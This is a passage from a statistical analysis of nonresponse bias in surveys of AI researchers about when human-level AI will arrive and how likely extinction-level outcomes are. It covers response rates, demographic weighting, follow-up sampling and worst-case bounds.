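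Missing records could also exaggerate the gap in seniority. Grace and colleagues left people out of the averages for citations and seniority if they couldn't find the information. First-year doctoral students probably have the fewest public records, so the people left out were probably junior. Suppose starting dates were missing for 10% of nonrespondents and 5% of respondents, and that these people had been in the field for three years on average. Including them would shrink the gap from the published 2.5 years to about two.

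Testing many characteristics also raises the chance that some differences will look significant by luck. The 2016 comparison involved 12 tests. If respondents and nonrespondents had been identical and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still have been 46%. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.004. The p-values for years in the field and the logarithm of citations are well below this threshold. The p-value for the share of women is above it. The p-value for the share of men is below it, partly because gender was missing more often for nonrespondents.

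The 2023 figure for women is also weak evidence on its own. Grace and colleagues say that women were around one in ten of the people compared. If women made up 10% of the nonrespondents, the 66% ratio is based on about 24 women among the 369 respondents and 59 among the 589 nonrespondents, and the difference is just short of statistical significance. But women were less common among respondents in 2016, 2019 and 2023, and chance is unlikely to explain three results in the same direction.

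The 2016 difference for Asia was well within the range of chance. When Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, they received 84 replies. Of those who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. This difference was significant on its own but not in a regression that included other characteristics, though with only 84 replies the regression could easily have missed a real effect. Together with the 84% from 2023, the results suggest that researchers with an Asian background answer somewhat less often than others.

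### Whether these groups hold different opinions

When a survey underrepresents a group, the resulting bias is roughly the shortfall in the group's share of respondents multiplied by the difference between its members' opinions and everyone else's. Suppose a group makes up 28% of the people invited but 18% of respondents, and its members are ten percentage points less likely than others to put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The published percentage of respondents who put the risk that high would then be only one point too high. The 28% and 18% shares are about right for industry researchers if 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry, which is an assumption made for this example.

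Industry and academic researchers gave similar answers in 2023. The table shows medians from Grace and colleagues. The last two columns come from the question about the long-run impact of HLMI.

| Respondents in 2023 | Extinction questions | "Extremely bad" | "Extremely good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 5% | 5% | 12.75% |
| Academia | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% | 5% | 15% |
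| First degree in North America | 5% | 5% | 10% |

People in industry were slightly more hopeful about very good outcomes, and their median for very bad ones was the same. Because so many people answer in round numbers, groups can have equal medians even when their opinions differ. Still, judging by the example above, a ten-point difference between industry and academia would hardly affect the result for the whole field.

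#### Seniority and citations

Senior and highly cited researchers don't seem to have very different views, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a person expected HLMI. Their regression allows a rough estimate of how much the missing senior researchers could matter. A person one standard deviation more senior, or about nine years, expected HLMI to take about 10% longer, with a margin of error from 15% sooner to 42% later. Nonrespondents were 2.5 years more senior than respondents, less than a third of a standard deviation. If seniority were the only difference between the two groups, the 2016 forecast of 45 years would be about one year too short, or about four years too short at the upper end of the margin of error.

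In 2023, Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on forecasts of HLMI, and reported that seniority had little effect on the probability of an extremely bad outcome. For the forecasts, they divided respondents into four groups by seniority and, separately, four by citations, with 36 to 65 people in each. With groups that small, a moderate difference would probably go undetected. Two groups of 60 would have to differ by about 18 percentage points in the share who give an extinction-level outcome a probability of 10% or more for the difference to be statistically significant.

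The preprint described most demographic factors as having "minimal influence" on beliefs about HLMI. The journal version seems to correct this by stating only that most of them had no statistically significant association with people's answers, which is a weaker and more accurate claim.

#### Gender

Women in the 2023 wave generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad, so their low response rate should make the published probabilities of both extremes slightly too high. AI Impacts argues that the error must be small because there are so few women in the field. For example, if women were 10% of the people invited and 7% of respondents, and were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more, the published share of respondents who did so would be only 0.6 points too high.

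#### Region

Region is the one characteristic with a large, repeated link to opinion. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia gave forecasts 49% shorter than researchers who had studied in North America. That difference was no longer significant once the regression also included questionnaire features. In 2023, respondents from Asian universities expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

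The difference between regions depends heavily on the question. The 2016 respondents from Asia and North America almost agreed on when machines could replace truck drivers (10.2 and 10.6 years), but they were more than 60 years apart on the full automation of labour. In 2023, respondents from Asia gave a higher median on the extinction questions but the same median as other groups (5%) for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI. They also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, so they were not simply more pessimistic.

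AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this bias would show AI arriving sooner and posing more risk, the opposite of what critics of the survey suspect. The direction is probably right, but the effect is small. Grace and colleagues sort the HLMI forecasts of 1,609 people by region, and 624 of them (39%) had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, they made up about 46% of everyone invited. Given the 11-year gap between the two groups' forecasts, correcting this seven-point shortfall would move the overall forecast by less than a year, compared with the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

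If people who studied in Asia were 15 percentage points more likely to give extinction a probability of 10% or more, restoring their full share of the sample would raise the overall share giving such an answer by about one point. Underrepresentation of women pushes the result the other way, by a similar or smaller amount. Weighting the answers to correct for all these groups would therefore have little effect on the headline results.

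Where people publish seems to matter even less. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Publication venue is also the only fact organisers know about everyone they invite, so they could report the response rate for each venue without looking anyone up.

### What public records cannot reveal

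Background only weakly predicts opinion, so a shortage of senior or industry researchers among respondents does little to bias the results. For the same reason, comparing the backgrounds of respondents and nonrespondents is a poor way to test whether people with particular opinions were more likely to answer, which is the selection critics worry about.

Respondents and nonrespondents could match on every public record even if worried researchers were more likely to answer within every group. In the paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues write that they can rule out a large bias from the characteristics they measured, but not bias from other characteristics.

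In the preprint on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues argue that similar answers across questions, surveys, employers and regions appear to be robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact mix of academics and company employees who answered. But everyone compared had chosen to take the survey, so their agreement is weak evidence about the views of those who hadn't.

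The 2019 follow-up offers a way around this problem because everyone Zhang and colleagues contacted again had already given their opinions in 2016, including those who ignored the second invitation. The 49 people whose answers could be matched across the two surveys had a 2016 forecast for HLMI of 2062, compared with 2058 for all 2016 respondents. This slightly later forecast fits the low share of returning respondents who had studied in Asia, but with only 49 people, a four-year difference could easily be due to chance.

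Comparing their answers about extremely bad outcomes would be more useful. If people who gave high probabilities in 2016 were much more likely to return in 2019, that would be direct evidence that worry affects participation. The comparison would still leave out anyone who refused in 2016, and those people may have the strongest objections to the survey.

Organisers could also look up public facts that are more closely tied to opinion than citation counts are. Two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI appeared in the months before the 2023 wave, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Center for AI Safety. Both organisations published signatories' names, which the organisers could match by computer against all 18,459 working addresses, with some manual checking of common names. If 4% of respondents and 2% of nonrespondents had signed, worried researchers would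 have been about twice as likely to answer, at least among those worried enough to sign a letter. There is no equally prominent list of sceptics, so the organisers would have to find them another way, such as by searching the papers and public posts of a few hundred people from each group.

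## Evidence from refusers, late repliers and people who stop partway

A signature on an open letter is only a rough guide to what a nonrespondent thinks. Survey organisers can learn more by persuading some nonrespondents to answer. They can also study people who needed several reminders or gave up partway through, since these people almost didn't respond.

### Asking refusers again

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore their 2012–13 questionnaire. (They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a looser definition than the ESPAI's.) The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, was one such person. He was a keynote speaker at one of the conferences whose attendees they invited, and he replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased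 questionnaire."

Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 nonrespondents at random and urged them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help measure bias. Eleven had attended the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 17 were among the 100 most-cited AI authors. Three of the 28 answered. They report how far each of these three people's dates for HLMI differed from the figures for that person's group, so adding the differences to the group figures gives the three people's own dates.

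| Year by which HLMI reaches a probability of | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference, group median | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Philosophy conference, the one extra answer | 2031 | 2083 or 2103 | 2245 or 2249 |
| Most-cited authors, group median | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Most-cited authors, average of the two extra answers | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |

Two cells contain two years because the published differences from the mean and from the median don't quite agree.

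Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, although they warned that the sample was very small. The two nonrespondents from the group of most-cited authors expected it much sooner than that group did. But the philosophy attendee put the 50% date at least 35 years after the median for the attendee's group. That date was earlier than the group's mean only because a few people named very distant years, which pulled the mean far above the median.

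Three answers can't rule out even a strong bias. If three quarters of nonrespondents expected HLMI later than their group's median, a random sample of three would still include at least two who expected it earlier about 16% of the time. The other 25 people ignored the personal email too, and they probably included the firmest refusers. The comparison covered only dates, so it provides no evidence about how nonrespondents saw the risks.

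Some sceptics did answer the questionnaire. Seven of the 170 respondents said that HLMI would never become even 50% likely, but Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers when they calculated the average dates. The ESPAI keeps such answers, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years.

The survey's four groups suggest that people who are more worried about AI may be more willing to respond. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe, was 24% among attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among the philosophy attendees, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among members of the Greek association. Response rates fell in the same order, from 65% to 10%. This is weak evidence, because the two most responsive groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised,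 and they may have answered out of courtesy, whatever they thought about the risk.

### Reasons given for refusing in 2024

In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link where they could quickly explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of about 17,800 used it. Two of the 12 said they declined partly because they were concerned that such research would help people who advocate slowing AI progress, or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

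Grace says this tiny poll suggests that opinion could account for about 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks the true figure is probably lower. Two out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48% even if the 12 had been a random sample, and they were not, since people with a strong objection are probably more likely to explain themselves. But as Grace points out, someone who says "don't have time" might have found the time if they had been more concerned about AI.

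She also argues that the results would change little if 10% of nonrespondents had refused because of their opinions. Suppose this was true in 2023, that none of these refusers would have given 10% or more on the general extinction question, and that all other nonrespondents held the same views as respondents. The share of researchers giving 10% or more would then be about 43% instead of 47%. That difference of about four points is small compared with the overall share, but it is about as large as the rise between the 2023 and 2024 waves.

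### Following up a random sample

The standard way to do what Müller and Bostrom attempted comes from *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946), by the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz. They proposed sending a cheap postal questionnaire to everyone in a sample, then interviewing a random selection of those who didn't reply. Interviews are expensive, but the organisers need only enough to estimate the views of nonrespondents as a group. They then combine the results for respondents and nonrespondents, weighting each group by its share of the sample.

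If the organisers had done this for the 2023 ESPAI, nearly all the uncertainty would have come from the follow-up, because it would have represented 85% of the people invited. With 200 follow-up answers, the margin of error would have been five to six percentage points. That is wider than the margin for the original 1,321 answers, but it would have applied to everyone invited, not only those who responded.

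The table shows how many follow-up answers the organisers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference from the 1,321 people who answered the general question. The last column assumes that 70% of the people in the follow-up eventually answer.

| Nonrespondents' share giving 10% or more | Resulting bias in the published 47% | Follow-up answers needed | Nonrespondents to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
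| 42% | 4 points | about 1,900 | about 2,700 |
| 37% | 8.5 points | about 215 | about 310 |
| 32% | 13 points | about 80 | about 115 |
| 27% | 17 points | about 40 | about 60 |

A follow-up of about 310 people would therefore reveal any bias large enough to change how the survey should be read, but a bias of four points would be much harder to find. Paying $200 for each of the 215 answers would cost the organisers $43,000, less than a third of the maximum they could have paid respondents in 2023.

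Getting 70% of nonrespondents to answer would be difficult. At the success rate of Müller and Bostrom's emails, the organisers would have to contact about 2,000 people to get 215 answers, and those answers would come only from the nonrespondents who were easiest to persuade. To reach 70%, the organisers would have to do much more for each person, such as telephoning, asking a colleague to write, or cutting the questionnaire to one or two questions.

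Shortening the questionnaire could itself change the answers, because ordinary respondents reach the extinction questions only after answering many others. To check for this, the organisers could send the short version to a random part of the original list from the start and compare its early respondents with people who answered the full version.

### People who answer only after reminders

Another method takes less work because it uses answers that organisers already have. It assumes that people differ in how much prompting they need. Some reply to the first email, some need four reminders, and some would need more reminders than the organisers send. If so, late repliers should resemble nonrespondents more than early repliers do, and a trend from early to late answers should indicate what the nonrespondents think.

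Suppose that 50% of early repliers and 44% of late repliers gave a probability of at least 10% on the general extinction question in 2023. If nonrespondents held the same views as late repliers, the figure for everyone invited would be about 44%. If the share kept falling, to 38% among nonrespondents, the overall figure would be about 39%. No one can tell from the data which assumption is right.

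Research on other surveys gives the method mixed support. In *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* (1977), Armstrong and Overton analysed published postal surveys and found that extrapolating the trend from early to late replies gave better estimates of the bias than assuming there was none. But in *Using Survey Participants to Estimate the Impact of Nonparticipation* (1995), Lin and Schaeffer checked a survey about child support against court records and found that the people hardest to interview were not an adequate guide to those who never took part.

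One likely reason is that reminders mainly reach people who missed the invitation. In the Norwegian study by Dutz and colleagues, these people were very different from those who had read it and declined. An AI professor who answers after the fourth email may have been travelling, and her answers are weak evidence about the views of a colleague who deleted all the emails because he thinks the subject is nonsense. Late repliers are therefore better evidence about busy people than about sceptics, who are the main concern of the survey's critics.

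No survey of AI researchers appears to have published results broken down by response date or reminder. Grace and colleagues list the dates of their reminders but don't compare answers received before and after them. Müller and Bostrom sent reminders after 10 and 20 days and gave most people individual links, so they could have made this comparison for three of their four groups.

Reminders roughly doubled the ESPAI's response rate in 2022, so about half of the respondents needed at least one. If the same was true in 2023, comparing respondents who needed a reminder with those who didn't could detect a gap of about four percentage points in the share who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome of HLMI at 10% or more.

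The organisers could compare early and late repliers without contacting anyone, since online survey platforms normally record when each person answers. A clear trend would be a warning that the survey may be biased. Finding no trend would be only mildly reassuring, partly because everyone in the main 2023 group answered within ten days of the invitation, so the late repliers were only about a week behind the early ones.

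### People who stop partway

Organisers can directly observe one kind of reluctance, when someone opens the survey and then leaves. In 2023, 95% of people who answered anything finished the survey, which according to AI Impacts apparently means that they saw the last question. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished in 2022. The reason for the difference is unclear.

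In the FAQ, Grace calculates how much break-offs and skipped questions could have shifted the 2023 medians. She assumes that the 5% of respondents who stopped early were the least concerned 5%, and that the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question at the end. Out of 100 respondents, that leaves about 90 answers, and the missing ten people are the least concerned. The median for all 100 is next to the 50th most concerned person, who is slightly below the middle of the remaining 90. Grace puts this position at the 45th percentile of the published answers, or the 47.5th if nobody skipped the question. The answer at both positions is still 5%.

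This calculation is stricter than necessary. It assumes a loss of 10%, but 95% of all respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, so the actual loss was about 5%. Grace applies the test only to medians of 5%. The table extends it to other results by assuming that every missing person would have answered below the threshold. The median stays at or above the threshold if the share in the last column is at least 50%.

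| Result | Threshold | Published share at or above it | Missing answers | Worst-case share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 5% | 57.8% | 3% | 56% |
| 2023, three extinction versions combined | 5% | at least 55% | 5% | at least 52% |
| 2023, control version | 10% | 51% | about 5% | 48% |
| 2024, three extinction versions combined | 10% | 51% | 6% | 48% |
| 2022, extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 5% | about 68% (estimate) | up to 27% | 49% |

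The 2023 medians of 5% hold, as Grace says, but the medians of 10% don't. For 2024, Portfolio reports 1,489 answers to the three extinction versions, so 91 of the 1,580 respondents gave no usable answer. If all 91 had answered below 10%, the combined median would also have been below 10%.

The 2022 result depends on an estimate of how many respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of at least 5%. In that wave, 48% gave at least 10%. In 2023, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and the same proportion in 2022 would bring the total to about 68%. If everyone who stopped early left this question unanswered and would have given less than 5%, the median would fall just below 5%. It would stay at 5% if as few as about one in 40 of them would have given 5% or more.

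The worst case is also too harsh here, because this question came early in the survey and some of those who stopped had probably already answered it. The extinction versions came at the end, so almost everyone who stopped in 2022 would have missed them. In the worst case, their combined median would stay at 5% only if about 69% of the people who answered gave at least 5%.

### Whether few break-offs mean few refusals

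Very few people who started the survey left partway, so Grace of AI Impacts thinks it would be surprising if many others had refused because they expected questions about extinction. If such questions put many researchers off, she reasons, some would discover them only after starting and would then leave.

This is good evidence about people who started the survey without knowing its subject, which the vague invitation made more likely. Half of the respondents were also asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. But it is much weaker evidence about people who already knew the survey and deleted the email, because they never started it. The argument therefore became weaker as the survey became better known.

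Ignoring an email is also easier than abandoning a questionnaire. A sceptic who has already spent ten minutes on the survey, and expects $50 for it, can answer 0% to a question about extinction and carry on. The same person might have declined the survey if the invitation had mentioned extinction.

The 2022 wave doesn't fit the argument well either. A much larger share of people stopped partway in 2022 (27%) than in 2023, but the response rate was slightly higher in 2022, so break-offs don't seem to be a good indicator of earlier refusals. The two probably have largely separate causes, such as the length of the questionnaire for break-offs and the number of emails people receive for refusals.

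The figure of 95% also leaves out the 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, who left without answering anything. Grace thinks many of them probably left before reaching the page that mentioned extinction. Together with the respondents who stopped before answering about HLMI's impact, they bring the number missing from that result to 566 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey. Of those who did answer, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If none of the missing people would have done so, the share would fall to 48% and the median would drop below 5%. The median would stay at 5% if one in eight of them had given such an answer.

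The question about HLMI's impact was also the mandatory one, and Grace and colleagues report that 100% of those who saw it answered it. That figure probably excludes people who closed the survey when they reached the question, since it would be remarkable if nobody had. Of the 128 respondents who stopped early, 74 left without answering it. They may have objected to the question or lost interest early, as people often do in online surveys.

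The organisers could separate these explanations by placing the question on the third page for a random half of the people who open the survey and near the end for the other half. With about 1,600 people in each group, they could detect a difference of around 2.5 percentage points in the share who leave during the first three pages. That would measure how strongly the question puts off people who have opened the survey, but not how many others didn't open it because they expected the question.

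## Weighting the answers to match the invited population

Organisers who know that women or senior researchers answered less often can correct for it after the survey has closed. They let each answer from an underrepresented group count for more than one, and each answer from an overrepresented group for less than one. Survey researchers call this weighting. If y is a respondent's answer and w is the weight it gets, the result is:

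weighted mean = sum of (w × y) ÷ sum of w

The methods below differ only in how they choose the weights.

### Post-stratification

The simplest method, post-stratification, sorts each person into exactly one group, called a cell. Each respondent's weight is their cell's share of the people invited, divided by its share of the respondents.

Suppose women were 10% of the people invited to the 2023 ESPAI and responded at 66% of the overall rate, which would make them 6.6% of respondents. Suppose also that they were ten percentage points less likely than men to give a probability of 10% or more on the general extinction question, a gap chosen so that the two groups together produce the published 47%.

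| Group | Share of respondents | Share of people invited | Weight | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.6% | 10% | 1.52 | 37.7% |
| Men | 93.4% | 90% | 0.96 | 47.7% |

Weighting lowers the overall share from 47.0% to 46.7%. If the 66% is a comparison of respondents with nonrespondents, as in the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, women were about 9.5% of those invited, and weighting still lowers the share by 0.3 points.

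The correction has its own margin of error because the organisers looked up only 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Assuming the same ten-point gap in opinion, the true correction could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6 points.

The correction for region has the opposite effect. The earlier estimate was that people with a first degree from Asia made up 46% of those invited but 39% of respondents, so each of them gets a weight of 1.19 and everyone else gets 0.88. This weighting makes the HLMI forecast about 0.8 years earlier. If people who studied in Asia were 15 percentage points more likely to answer 10% or more on the general extinction question, it also adds about one percentage point to the share giving that answer.

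The same method can correct for seniority. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of at least 5%. The share was 59.0% among people with at least 1,000 citations, but 51.4% among those with ten or more years in their current field and 48.0% among those with twenty or more. The table lists the corrections. The shares of invited people in the last two rows are assumptions, as is the 22% of respondents with ten or more years in their field.

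| Characteristic | Share of respondents | Share of people invited | Published result | Change after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.6% | 10% | 47% gave 10% or more, general extinction question | −0.3 points |
| First degree in Asia | 39% | 46% | 47% gave 10% or more, general extinction question | +1.1 points |
| First degree in Asia | 39% | 46% | HLMI by 2047 | 0.8 years earlier |
| At least 1,000 citations | 14% | 20% | 57.8% gave 5% or more, extremely bad outcome | +0.1 points |
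| Ten or more years in field | 22% | 30% | 57.8% gave 5% or more, extremely bad outcome | −0.7 points |

None of these changes would alter a headline median. To find a weighted median, the organisers line up the answers from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach half the total. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the median the same. The median on the general extinction question would rise from 5% to 10% only if weighting by region lifted the share answering 10% or more from 47% to 50%. For that to happen, 72% of the people who studied in Asia would have to give such an answer, compared with 31% of everyone else.

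### Raking over several characteristics

Post-stratification becomes difficult when organisers want to correct for several characteristics at once. Two genders, four regions, two kinds of employer, two levels of citations and four levels of seniority make 128 cells. The 369 respondents whose details the organisers looked up would average about three per cell, and many cells would have no respondents to weight.

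Raking avoids this by matching one characteristic at a time. The organisers adjust the weights until the gender shares are right, then adjust them again until the regional shares are right. The second adjustment shifts the gender shares slightly, so they repeat both steps until the weights barely change. They need only the totals for each characteristic, not for each combination, such as women from Asia.

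The next table rakes an invented group of 1,000 respondents to 10% women and 46% with a first degree from Asia.

| Group | Respondents | After matching gender | After matching region | Final total | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Asia | 20 | 30 | 36 | 37 | 1.85 |
| Women, elsewhere | 46 | 70 | 61 | 63 | 1.37 |
| Men, Asia | 370 | 357 | 424 | 423 | 1.14 |
| Men, elsewhere | 564 | 543 | 479 | 477 | 0.85 |

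After the first two steps, women count as 97 people instead of 100, and another cycle corrects this. With the same assumptions about opinion as before, the two adjustments partly cancel out. The share giving 10% or more on the general extinction question rises from 47% to 47.7%.

Because raking uses only the totals for each characteristic, it can miss a shortage of respondents with a particular combination of characteristics. If women from Asia were especially unlikely to answer, beyond what their gender and region separately predict, they would still be underrepresented after weighting.

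### Weights from a response model

A third method estimates each respondent's response propensity, or probability of answering, and uses its inverse as the weight. Someone with a 10% chance of answering gets a weight of 10, because they stand for about ten similar people who were invited. If the propensities are right, the method removes nonresponse bias because everyone invited counts equally on average. A person with propensity p and answer y responds with probability p and gets a weight of 1/p, so their expected contribution is p × (1/p) × y = y.

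Organisers cannot observe response propensities directly, so they estimate them with a regression that uses facts about both respondents and nonrespondents to predict who answered. Zhang and colleagues ran such a regression for their 2019 survey to look for response bias, but they did not turn its predictions into weights.

With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the method gives the same result as post-stratification. If 30% of nonrespondents in 2023 worked in industry, about 9.7% of industry researchers and about 17% of everyone else answered, so their weights would be about 10 and 6. A model with more characteristics can use citation counts or years without grouping them into bands, but it can also produce extreme weights. If the effects of being a woman, working in industry and having at least 1,000 citations multiplied together, a woman in industry with that many citations would have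 had a propensity of just under 5% and a weight of about 21. A few such respondents could noticeably change the result, so organisers often cap the largest weights and accept a little bias in return.

### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights make a result noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation, usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise:

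effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ sum of w²

Unlike Meng's measure of the same name, this one counts only random error and ignores bias.

For the raked example, the formula gives an effective sample size of 960 instead of 1,000. A similar loss would reduce the effective sample size for the general extinction question from 1,321 to about 1,270, which would hardly change the margin of error. The loss grows quickly with larger weights. If a tenth of those respondents had four times the weight of the others, the 1,321 answers would be only as precise as about 890 equally weighted answers.

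A loss of that size can be worth accepting if weighting removes a large bias. For the ESPAI, the known corrections are about a point or less, while the margin of error on the general question is nearly three points either way.

### Why weighting cannot remove selection on interest

All three methods assume that respondents and nonrespondents who share the characteristics used for weighting hold the same opinions on average. Post-stratifying by gender, for example, assumes that the women who ignored the email have the same average opinions as the women who answered it. If interest in AI risk affects who answers within each gender, that assumption is false.

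The table shows this with the earlier invented list of 10,000 researchers, in which worried people would give 40% as their answer and the others 5%. A fifth of each gender is worried. Women respond two thirds as often as men with the same opinion, and worried people respond nearly 1.8 times as often as others of the same gender.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Worried, among invited | Worried, among respondents | Respondents' mean |
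|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 104 | 20% | 31% | 15.8% |
| Men | 9,000 | 1,404 | 20% | 31% | 15.8% |

Women are 6.9% of respondents, and weighting restores their share to exactly 10%. The mean stays at 15.8%, although the true mean is 12%, because the weighting only shifts weight from self-selected men to self-selected women. Weighting by citations would fail for the same reason if worried people were more willing to answer at every citation level.

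Weighting can even increase the bias. Suppose 20% of researchers are worried in both industry and academia, but worried people are three times as likely as others to respond in industry and only 1.5 times as likely in academia. If industry researchers are 18% of respondents, about 30% of all respondents are worried. Weighting industry up to 28%, its share of the invited population, raises that estimate to about 32%, further from the true 20%, because it gives more weight to the group where worry affects response most.

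Weighting can leave a large error in place. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey, for example, was still far from the true figure after weighting.

A useful weighting characteristic has to be related to both willingness to answer and opinion, and the organisers have to know how common it is among everyone invited. The ESPAI's question about how much respondents had already thought about the subject probably comes closest to meeting the first condition. But nobody knows how the people who never opened the questionnaire would have answered it, so the organisers have no figure for the invited population to weight towards. An analyst can still assume a range of values for that figure to test how sensitive the result is to it, but this does not correct the result.

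### Which surveys of AI researchers use weights

Grace and colleagues describe no weighting for nonresponse in either the 2022 or the 2023 wave of the ESPAI. AI Impacts invited a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022 and everyone with a known address in 2023. Everyone on the list in a given year therefore had the same chance of being invited, so weights could only be needed to correct for differences in who answered. Grace and colleagues don't explain the choice, but they report finding no response bias that would greatly affect the results. The corrections above are small enough that the choice is reasonable.

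The organisers do weight the two ways of asking about dates, combining the version that fixes the years and the version that fixes the probabilities "with equal weight", according to Grace and colleagues. This weighting affects the forecast far more than any demographic correction. The forecast for HLMI was 34 years when the question fixed the years, 17 when it fixed the probabilities and 24 in the published combination. Using only the fixed-probabilities version would bring the date forward by seven years, nearly nine times as much as correcting for region.

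Publication venue would be the easiest characteristic to weight by, but it would change the forecasts very little. Grace and colleagues report that HLMI forecasts from respondents in the two original conferences and the four added venues differed by about a quarter of a year. If the mix of venues among respondents were off by ten percentage points, correcting it would move the HLMI forecast by about nine days. The two groups' forecasts for the full automation of labour differed by about six years, so the same correction would move that forecast by about seven months.

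Zhang and colleagues also mention no weights in their account of the 2019 sample and analysis. Of their 524 respondents, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions. A technical error that left some questions out of part of the questionnaires may explain some of the missing answers. The researchers excluded 14 more respondents for unusable answers, which left 296 forecasters, or 11% of the 2,652 people invited. Weights would have had to account for these losses, because weights that made the 524 respondents match the invited population would not necessarily have made the 296 match it.

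The organisers of other surveys know less about the population they would weight to. The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers used an open call, so its organisers have no list of nonrespondents. They could still weight respondents to match their target group on the number of papers published. Pew's 2025 survey covered AI experts, a group that is hard to define and has no complete list. Weights could at best match its respondents to the list the organisers started from.

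The 2024 ESPAI has a related problem, because its invitation list includes people invited by mistake, and weighting the answers to match the full list would adjust them to represent those people too. The organisers would first have to estimate the makeup of the eligible part of the list.

Tom Adamczewski's later reanalysis of the 2023 data, announced in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, has new charts and several improvements to the original analysis, but it doesn't settle whether weights would matter. Its code is open source, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so outsiders could add weights themselves. For raking, they would also need the counts behind the comparison of respondents and nonrespondents, but Grace and colleagues give only a few ratios in their paper. AI Impacts could publish those counts without identifying anyone.

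## How much selection would overturn the headline results

Weighting can correct only for what organisers know about nonrespondents, and they don't know how worried nonrespondents are about AI. But analysts can calculate how strongly worry would have to affect participation for a published result to be wrong, then judge whether an effect that large is believable.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that analysts should start with what the data show if they assume nothing at all about the missing people. For a percentage, they calculate the result as if no nonrespondent held the opinion, and again as if every nonrespondent held it. With r for the response rate and p for the share of respondents who hold the opinion:

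lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

In the 2023 ESPAI, 15% of the people invited answered, and 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of at least 10%. The share of everyone invited who would give that answer must therefore be between about 6% and 91%.

Neither extreme is a realistic estimate, but the lower one is still useful because it represents about 1,030 authors from six leading venues who did give such an answer. AI Impacts notes that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The survey disproves that claim, however strong the selection was.

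If more than half of the answers are missing, the median for everyone invited could be anywhere on the scale. In 2023, it would have been 0% if all the nonrespondents had answered 0%, and 100% if they had all answered 100%.

Bounds on a median are useful only at much higher response rates. In the 2024 wave, according to Hanania, a quarter of the answers on extinction or extreme disempowerment were at or below 1%, the median was 10%, and a quarter were at or above 25%. Suppose 200 of 300 invited people had given answers with this distribution. If the 100 missing people would all have answered lower, the median of the 300 would be the 50th lowest of the 200 answers, which is 1%. If they would all have answered higher, it would be 25%. Even with a response rate of two thirds, the median could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

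### The selection ratio

The lower bound of 6% requires an extreme, roughly tenfold difference in response rates. Everyone who would have given a probability of at least 10% must have answered the survey, compared with about 10% of everyone else.

That multiple is the selection ratio, k. Suppose a share q of the people invited hold an opinion and are k times as likely to answer as the rest. For every (1 − q) respondents without the opinion, there are k × q respondents with it, so the share among respondents is:

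p = k × q ÷ (k × q + 1 − q)

Solving this for q gives the share among everyone invited:

q = p ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))

The table applies this to an opinion held by 40% of respondents in a survey with a 15% response rate.

| Selection ratio k | Share among everyone invited | People with the opinion who answer | Others who answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 20% | 13% |
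| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 6% | 96% | 10% |

A ratio below 1 means that people with the opinion are less likely to answer, so the survey understates how common it is.

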